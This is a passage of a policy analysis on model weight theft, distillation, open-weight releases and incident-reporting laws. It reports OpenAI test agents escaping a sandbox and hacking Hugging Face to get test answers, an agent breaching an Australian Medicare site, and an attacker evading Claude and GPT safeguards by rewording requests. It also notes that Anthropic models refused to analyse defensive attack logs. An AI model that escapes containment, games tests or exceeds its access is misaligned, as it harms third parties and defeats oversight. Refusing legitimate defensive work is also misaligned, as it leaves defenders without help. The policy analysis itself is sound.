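No independent rating of leading developers' security for 2026 appears to be public. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's security levels to the techniques behind AI models, which are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in conversations and people's heads. They think most leading developers might already follow the lower-level practices and that an ordinary company could probably reach level 3. Reaching levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works and might require government help. Leading developers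 can probably stop many criminals, but it seems unwise to assume that any of them can stop a determined leading state.

A developer's security also affects how much a government should conclude from a lack of evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that officials initially put the chance of a theft at 10%, and the developer then searches its records and finds nothing. The chance falls to about 1% if the search would have revealed 90% of thefts, but only to about 7% if it would have revealed 30%. A clean report from a company with poor records should therefore reassure officials very little.

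### Copying answers instead of weights

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. In their September 2026 warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accuse six companies of collecting billions of tokens from US models since late 2024. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that three of these companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

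The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them, and reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

RAND lists distillation, in which a developer trains a second model on the original's outputs, as a threat to model weights. It can be as dangerous as theft because the second model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and the developer may publish the second model's weights. According to the three agencies, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the open-weight model that completed a simulated network attack.

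It is hard to tell how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Fable 5. Fable 5 had been available to the public for a few weeks at most when Kimi K3 came out in July. Just Security accepts that outsiders cannot easily measure what a distillation campaign adds, because the gain depends on which ability is copied and how well the second developer uses the data.

Just Security nevertheless proposes that the US president declare a national emergency over the foreign misappropriation of leading American models. The government would first restrict exports to the companies responsible. The declaration would then let it sanction individuals and limit the companies' use of American cloud computing. Full financial sanctions would follow if the companies did not stop. This kind of emergency is a legal step towards months of economic pressure, and it does not require any particular model to be dangerous.

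Distillation would be a poor trigger for urgent orders about a dangerous model. Distillation campaigns have gone on since 2024, so a rule based on them would have justified a continuous two-year emergency. Distillation is also common in legitimate work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

The original developer can also still respond to distillation. The agencies advise companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects to the last measure because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, is more optimistic and argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses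 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

A government worried about a distilled model should test that model. If Kimi K3 is dangerous, it is just as dangerous whether Moonshot AI copied its abilities from Fable 5 or developed them independently. Officials can still use evidence of distillation as a warning, since they can learn from it which abilities to test for and who may soon have them.

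### Late notice in 2026

Even when a developer discovers an incident, the government may not hear of it for weeks. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some evidence about such delays, although neither was a theft of weights.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

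Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

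News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian government offices that would coordinate a response. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took nine to pass the report to those offices. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have shortened only the time OpenAI took to report. Shortening the rest would have required better monitoring at OpenAI and a government contact point staffed day and night.

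Officials still had trouble establishing the facts. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dating the breach to 18 July, a month later than the date in the tabled documents. A minister said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing, 12 days after the email.

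In July, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of two models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents built on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

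James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, reported that Hugging Face waited ten days for OpenAI to tell it where the attack had come from. OpenAI may have spent some of that time tracing the agents, so the delay does not prove concealment. Meanwhile, Hugging Face had to analyse the attack without that information, and it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, because Anthropic's models refused to examine the attack logs.

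### Giving developers a reason to look

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs. After it reported the breach, Albanese publicly criticised the company and announced that an inquiry would consider whether it could face criminal charges. The criticism was fair, since OpenAI had been slow and had used the wrong address. But the Australian agencies had not detected the breach themselves, and a company that had never reviewed its runs would have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena likewise warn that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that provide information will face more scrutiny than those that do not.

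Developers have a stronger incentive to stay silent about a theft if reporting it can lead to a shutdown. Suppose a developer finds signs of a theft, and reporting them would bring a suspension that costs it $300 million. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the theft comes to light anyway and the developer faces the same suspension plus a fine. Staying silent is then cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $1.2 billion. If a report led only to an investigation that cost the developer $30 million, reporting would be cheaper even without a fine, because silence would still carry a 20% chance of the $300 million suspension.

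A safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from certain penalties if it reports promptly, could encourage developers to report thefts. The company should still be liable for poor security, since otherwise it could neglect its defences and escape the consequences by reporting the theft. A government cannot promise never to restrict a model after a report, because the theft may have created a danger to the public. But it could promise not to suspend a model as a punishment, and to consult the developer before imposing restrictions when there is time.

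A safe harbour does not help if the developer never looks for signs of theft or a leak. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments: if a company must report only what an assessment finds, and no law sets a minimum standard, the company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. For weights, the minimum standard could require developers to record every access to the file, keep the records for several years and let an outsider check them.

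Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft even when it has caused no harm. They suggest a short first notice, a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident, and rules to keep business secrets confidential. This would suit a theft, because a developer can say within hours that something is wrong but may need weeks to learn what was taken. Periodic reports and reports that do not name the company, which they also suggest, are better for minor incidents, because after a theft the government needs to know at once which model was stolen. They accept that the most severe incidents require a rapid response.

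Independent evaluators based at a developer could make it harder for the company to hide a theft or leak. They would need access to security records as well as to the models, because testing how a model behaves would probably not reveal that somebody had copied it. They would also need the right to alert the government without the company's permission. Embedding evaluators also creates a security risk, because each is another person with inside access, and the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The evaluators could do most of this work with permission to read the access logs but not to open the weights.

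### How much proof for which response?

Officials will rarely be certain that weights have been stolen, so a rule about theft has to specify how much evidence each response requires. It could distinguish three levels of proof.

| What officials can show | Likely evidence | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected access | Signs that an intruder reached machines holding the weights | Low for a private investigation, high if customers lose the model | Records expire, and the copying may still be under way |
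| Confirmed copying | Transfer records, or a recovered file that matches the developer's | Unnecessary orders and warnings if the copy is unusable or the holder harmless | The thief may share the weights, and defenders lose time to prepare |
| Confirmed possession by a hostile holder | Intelligence, an attempted sale or an attack | A dispute with a wrongly accused state, or action against the wrong group | The holder may attack first |

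Suspicion is enough to justify a private order to preserve records or freeze a rented server. Suppose that acting at once would prevent a net 100 units of harm if the theft is real, and cause 2 units if it is a false alarm. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft exceeds about 2%. If the government instead suspended a widely used model, preventing just as much harm in a real theft but causing 200 units in a false alarm, the chance would have to exceed two thirds. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April would have justified an urgent search for signs of copying, but hardly a declared emergency.

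Confirmed copying can justify orders to cloud companies and warnings to the people who run hospitals and power grids, though officials may still not know who has the weights or whether the copy is complete. A rule that requires confirmation will work better against careless criminals, disloyal employees and public leaks than against the best foreign intelligence services, which are the least likely to leave evidence. This weakness matters less for containment, since a government could hardly recover weights from such a service anyway, than for defence, because hospitals and grid operators would lose time to prepare. Officials could reduce that loss by sending confidential warnings on suspicion alone.

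Proof that a hostile state or group has the weights would be the strongest basis for a declaration, but it is also the hardest to obtain and to publish. An intelligence agency that found the weights on a foreign network might lose its source by saying so, and a government that accused the wrong state could provoke retaliation. A public leak is an exception, because once anyone can download the file, officials can assume that hostile groups have it. After a secret theft, the first clear proof of who holds the weights may be an attack, so a government that waited for such proof would often declare an emergency only after harm had occurred.

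## Should a deliberate open release count?

Weights cannot be recalled after an open release, just as they cannot after a theft. But unlike a thief, who breaks the law and hides, a developer that publishes weights usually acts lawfully, often announces the date beforehand, and gives the public something it values. Officials can easily prove that the weights were copied, but they have no small group of holders to find, because anyone with enough storage can have a copy the same day.

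Advance notice of an open release gives the government a chance to act beforehand, which it rarely has with a theft. But the government would be stopping a lawful publication that many people want, so it has to weigh the danger against what those people would lose.

### What people want from open weights

Technology companies campaigned for open weights in 2026, and supporters published an open letter in July. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the companies were responding to hints from US officials that they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. The article agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea. It says open models are good for competition because entrepreneurs can adapt them to specialised uses, but it opposes exempting them from rules on reducing risk.

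Some research is impossible without the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AISI published in July 2026, gives the institute's own safety research as an example. It also mentions advantages for ordinary users. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier, and no supplier can later change or withdraw the model.

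Open models are often cheaper too. One of AISI's long tests cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds to a critic who thinks open weights discourage investment in leading models. It argues for a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely.

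Other supporters care most about independence. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, and that many cannot afford to rely entirely on proprietary ones. They can adapt an open model to their own language and laws. The June 2026 order against Anthropic strengthened this argument for anyone outside the United States.

The claim that open weights help defenders is more contested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

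Both have a point, but the Hugging Face case doesn't fully support Delangue's conclusion. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was months behind the best hosted models. A government would therefore hinder defenders less by delaying the release of the most capable weights than by banning open models altogether.

### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

A new open release adds whatever abilities the best existing open model lacks. It may have no abilities beyond those of the best hosted model, but people can use it without safeguards or monitoring.

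How much that second difference matters depends on how well hosted safeguards work. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research, which examined his files, found that he often typed only vague requests and let Claude find the weak points and write the code. He told the models he was doing authorised security work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each by rewording the request.

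An equally capable open model would have given this attacker little extra help. The developers could still close his accounts once they learned of the attacks, whereas nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model. But a regulator who assumes that hosted models are safe will overestimate the marginal risk of open ones.

### How far behind are open models?

AISI measured the gap in cyber ability by finding which older hosted models perform about as well as a new open one. One part of the evaluation used 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded novice to ones that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack on its own, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers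 the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks.

The American testing centre, CAISI, ranked the model similarly. GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber ability of any open model when it was released, but it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The evaluators also tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to exploit them, but it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so in about 20 cases.

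Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but researchers at the independent group Epoch AI also found the model formidable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. With $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws and built an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who merely opened a web page. The attack worked on six recent versions of Firefox.

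Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest estimate of the cyber gap. Epoch AI also tracks the gap in general ability.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | AISI's internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 months |
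| GLM-5.2 | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Best open models since January 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | 4 months on average |

The methods differ too much to tell whether the cyber gap has widened since July. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because hosted models sometimes improve suddenly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. If open models stay six or seven months behind, anyone may be able to download a model with this ability by the middle of 2027. However, AISI warned in July that it could not predict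 from its figures whether open models would match the latest jumps.

### Can it be an emergency if everyone will have it by summer?

An open release brings forward a danger that may have been coming anyway. Whether that deserves urgent action depends on how much defenders can do in the meantime.

Suppose a new cyber ability first appears in a hosted model, and defenders using it need a year to repair what it can exploit. In this invented example, if attackers could download the ability immediately, it would cause 12 units of harm in the first month, 11 in the second, and so on, falling to zero after a year. If an equivalent open model is certain to arrive after eight months, the public will face 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units anyway. An open release after two months raises the total to 55, so publishing six months earlier causes more than four fifths of the harm. A release after seven months adds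 only 5 units.

Now suppose the ability is biological, defences take ten years, and the danger stays at 10 units a month until they are ready. An open release after two months leads to 1,180 units of harm, and one after eight months leads to 1,120, so delaying a single developer by six months prevents only about 5% of the harm. The fact that equivalents will soon be free is therefore a poor objection to delay in cybersecurity, where months of repairs make a large difference, but a good objection to delaying one developer in biology, unless the government can hold back the others as well.

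The tenth release at a given level of capability usually matters much less than the first, because criminals already have nine models to choose from. A later release may still matter if it is much cheaper to use or runs on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a fortieth as much as GLM-5.2 in AISI's network test, although it did not get as far. Officials should ask what an attack would cost as well as whether a model can carry it out.

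Kimi K3 was closer to the first open release of this capability than to the tenth, since the four models that had completed the 32-step attack in earlier tests all had closed weights. But the public could already use those models, two of them completed the attack in at least six of ten attempts, and the test network had no active defenders. Kimi K3's release was a good reason to warn companies with weak networks, but it would have been a poor basis for declaring an emergency.

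A developer can always justify an open release by saying that somebody else will soon publish similar weights. This argument is partly self-fulfilling, because each release makes it true for the next developer. If several companies are waiting to see who goes first, a government that persuades the leading company to hold off may delay all of them.

### Prepare for open models or hold them back?

Uren thinks governments have already lost what he calls "an unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models from bad actors. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren reads their warning as an admission that nobody can confine the technology to well-meaning users any longer. He wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone can run something like Mythos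 5 on a desktop computer, by putting less effort into export bans and compulsory safeguards and more into securing government and company networks.

AISI's evaluation supports counting a deliberate open release, because publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's control over it. If the model is more dangerous than any released before, publication also ends the period when defenders have its capabilities but most attackers do not.

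Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that it is worth giving defenders a model before attackers have it. The company gave the model to selected defenders in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. The flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and the Firefox experiment exploited the delay between a repair's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Even so, if Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have begun the same search as soon as defenders did.

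In the same newsletter, Uren defends police operations against criminal software, although their effects are often short-lived. Police disrupted a program called Bumblebee in May 2024, but it was back by October, and another program returned within three months. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn and considers it useful because criminals lose time and money and trust one another less. A six-month delay to an open release could be useful for the same reason, but it would also burden researchers and businesses, whereas police operations mainly burden criminals.

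Uren is right that governments should prepare as if the weights will get out, but when they get out still matters because preparation takes time. His argument is strongest for the routine hacking he describes, where older models are already good enough, and weakest for a first release that lets attackers do something new.

### Can a government stop publication?

The US government would struggle to find a legal power to prevent an open release. The January 2025 rule on AI exports, since rescinded, controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights. A developer could therefore have taken a model outside the rule by publishing its weights, even though publication is what an anti-proliferation rule most needs to prevent.

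The constitutional protection of free speech is another obstacle, since American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, which left the order without a purpose. An order against an open model would also lose its purpose once an equivalent model was public.

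Courts might not treat weights as speech. American appeals courts have protected source code, partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but weights are long lists of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A government that wanted to stop a release of weights would probably rely on this reasoning, but it would still need a statute that authorised the order.

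The president's emergency economic powers may not be enough to stop an open release. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president who has declared an emergency to block many dealings with foreigners. But it does not allow the president to prohibit the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, whatever their format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked orders against TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. A developer would argue that published weights are a file of numbers, and so are information too. The government could reply that weights are a working tool, and that the exception does not cover certain exports that the law already controls. The second argument would be stronger if the government had put the weights under export control before the emergency.

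None of these powers would reach the Chinese developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of formidable models. The US government could forbid American websites to host the files, but criminals could download them elsewhere. The article in Just Security predicts that if the government stopped American developers from publishing weights, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models instead. Another Just Security article, on software exports, argues that export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers of open models to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse within the United States.

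Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate, because a government that controls chip sales or access to rented chips can limit how many copies of a model a foreign group runs at once. Unpublished weights are another, because they can still be withheld.

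The Chinese government has more influence over these releases than any other government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that it could stop them, and infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investors and perhaps cloud customers, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's own interests might change this calculation, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches its internet closely. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, likewise see no guarantee that state support for open weights will continue.

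China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* describes a draft that would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Like the rescinded American rule, the draft would not restrict published weights. But if the licensing covers new models before they become public, it could give Chinese officials a say over their first release.

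### DeepSeek's separate approvals

Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, a model approved for the company's website does not automatically qualify for open release (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters on its servers. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

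DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each danger separately, because a model that is mediocre overall may lead in one area.

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | Standard assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but behind the leading closed models | Further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
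| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same approval, and documented proof of a sufficient margin below the company's red lines |

This procedure applies the idea of marginal risk. If Kimi K3 had been DeepSeek's model, it would have fallen into L2 for cyberattacks in July, since it was ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the best closed models. The procedure also shares a weakness of marginal risk. Once any company publishes a more dangerous model, the standard for L1 moves up, and DeepSeek can publish anything weaker under its ordinary procedure. L3 partly remedies this, because its red lines are meant to mark a level of danger and do not rise when a rival releases a model. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that DeepSeek took the red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which covers what a model can do, where it will run and who might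 misuse it.

Outsiders will find it hard to check how DeepSeek applies the policy. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis for the top tier. Its ethics committee has at least seven members. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, says they include people from the management, product and operations teams, and questions whether the policy's promises will hold when safety conflicts with profit. 观察者网 found on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website. The removal may have an innocent explanation, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) still treated the policy as current that day.

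Even so, the policy is a marked change. A year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for apparently releasing V3.2 without any safety testing. 观察者网 also reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to make their advanced models less capable of cyberattacks so that they can publish the weights with less risk. If this works, developers will have a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

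### Review before release

DeepSeek makes its decision before publication, and a government has even more reason to decide then, because its orders achieve much less once the public has the weights. The useful time for a government to act on a planned release is therefore when the developer announces it. A proliferation trigger that covered open releases would in practice be a rule for reviewing dangerous models before publication.

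The tests of Kimi K3 suggest how a review could work. Moonshot AI offered the hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July, a week after they could first use the model. They called their results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their overall score for its cyber ability came from a single set of problems. A month would have allowed a better assessment. CAISI did not publish its results for GLM-5.3 until 17 September, the month after that model's release.

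A review could require the developer to host a model for a fixed period before publishing its weights, and to give evaluators a copy without filters. The evaluators would try to remove its refusal training, as attackers will, and compare the result with the best open model. If the new model added little, the developer could publish on schedule. If it made a new kind of attack possible, the government could ask the developer to remove the dangerous ability, or to delay publication while defenders used the hosted version to find and repair flaws. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that a model's degree of openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be.

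The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently does not cover open ones so far. American practice therefore appears to focus on the models that a developer can still withdraw after a mistake.

Opponents will object that requiring a review before release amounts to licensing. A developer would have to announce its plans, submit the model and wait for officials who might refuse. Large companies can pay lawyers and wait, but a university laboratory may not be able to, so the review could weaken the competition that open models are supposed to provide. Officials could also block a release without formally refusing it by continuing to ask for more tests. And a rule that applied only to American developers would hold them back while Chinese developers published their models.

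Procedural rules could address part of this problem. A licence rule would bar a developer from publishing until officials agree, while a notice rule would let it publish after a set period unless officials had obtained a court order. The Supreme Court imposed a similar requirement on film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which made them either approve a film quickly or go to court and prove that it was not protected by the First Amendment. A review of model weights could likewise have a short deadline and put the burden of proof on the government. It could also apply only to models likely to exceed the best open model in a dangerous area, which would exempt nearly all developers.

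These limits reduce the objection but do not remove it. For the few models that officials would stop, the review is a form of licensing, and its supporters should say so. They would have to show that temporarily restricting a few releases is better than learning what each model can do after everyone has it. That case is reasonable in cybersecurity, where a few months of repairs can prevent much of the harm. It is harder to make if foreign developers are about to release an equivalent model, because an American delay would then give defenders only the weeks until that release.

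A government cannot order a foreign developer to delay an open release, but it can use any advance notice to prepare. If a company in Beijing offers a hosted model and names a date for publishing the weights, officials elsewhere can test the model immediately and tell hospitals and software makers what to repair first. They can start before the weights are published, and they don't need emergency powers to do so.

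## What do existing laws and bills treat as the trigger?

By December 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Europe had written several sets of rules on lost model weights. Most concern theft and leaks, because a developer that publishes its own weights has authorised the copying. The rules differ on whether a developer must report a loss that has harmed nobody, and whether such a loss allows officials to issue an emergency order.

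California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Three bills in the U.S. House of Representatives address weights in some detail: the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

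| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer report a theft of weights that has harmed nobody? | Does such a theft permit an emergency order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | No such power |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | No | No such power |
| EU code of practice | In use, but signing is voluntary | Yes, within 5 days | No such power in the code |
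| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Yes, within 7 days | No such power |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Only if the model itself obtained the weights, within 15 days | Only if the model itself obtained the weights |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Yes, within 72 hours | Only with a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |

If a person steals model weights and no harm results, half of these instruments therefore treat the theft as a reason to report, but none treats it as enough for an emergency order. This fits the general direction of AI law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such rules give officials information about a company but little power to intervene.

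### Why California and New York wait for an injury

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised access to a leading model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". In the earlier example of the electricity grid, the developer would not have to report the May theft until September, after patients had died, even though criminals used the copy in August.

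The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer whose model weights were stolen would therefore not have to warn anyone that people might soon be hurt unless the theft had already hurt somebody.

California had considered a stricter rule. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report a theft, leak or escape of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost, and wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added the incident rules in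 July, and Newsom signed it in September. The injury requirement dates from that summer and was probably meant to keep minor security breaches out of the new reporting system.

New York's law changed in a similar way. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered theft, accidental release and escape of weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law to create a common standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes both laws as requiring actual harm. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it doesn't apply to a theft that causes no actual harm.

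Both states thus gave up a test of increased risk, which would have worked better than an injury test. A risk test excludes an employee who opens the wrong folder but includes an intruder who copies a dangerous model, whereas an injury test excludes both.

California may still learn of a theft that causes no harm in other ways. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own policy. The law also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. But the state would still depend on somebody choosing to come forward. Illinois has since enacted its own law on leading models, which also includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

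### Five days for a breach in Europe

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mostly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and gives exfiltration of the weights as an example, whether by an intruder or by the model itself.

A company that signs the code has five days to send a first report of such a breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company has ten days to report a death. The shorter deadline for breaches makes sense if reports are meant to let officials act, because they may still be able to limit the spread of a stolen copy.

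The duty applies only to companies that sign the code, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. A company that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents under the AI Act, but it could argue that a theft doesn't count as one until it has caused harm.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The loss of weights is not a separate ground for these measures, so officials would have to rely on a breach of the act or on the danger of the model.

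### Reporting under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the bill to the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that appeared seven weeks earlier.

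The bill uses California's term "critical safety incident" but drops the injury requirement for weights. Any unauthorised access to a leading model's weights counts, as does any unauthorised change or exfiltration. The 72-hour period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for investigators to prove that the weights were copied. The developer must also tell the police within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike California's 24-hour rule, this one could apply on the day after a theft, because the theft is already a critical safety incident under the bill.

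The bill sets a low threshold for reporting. An employee who opens a model's weights file without permission causes a reportable incident, even if nothing is taken. The bill also covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, however old or harmless the model is when it is stolen. Most reports would probably lead to no further action, as with reports of missing pathogens.

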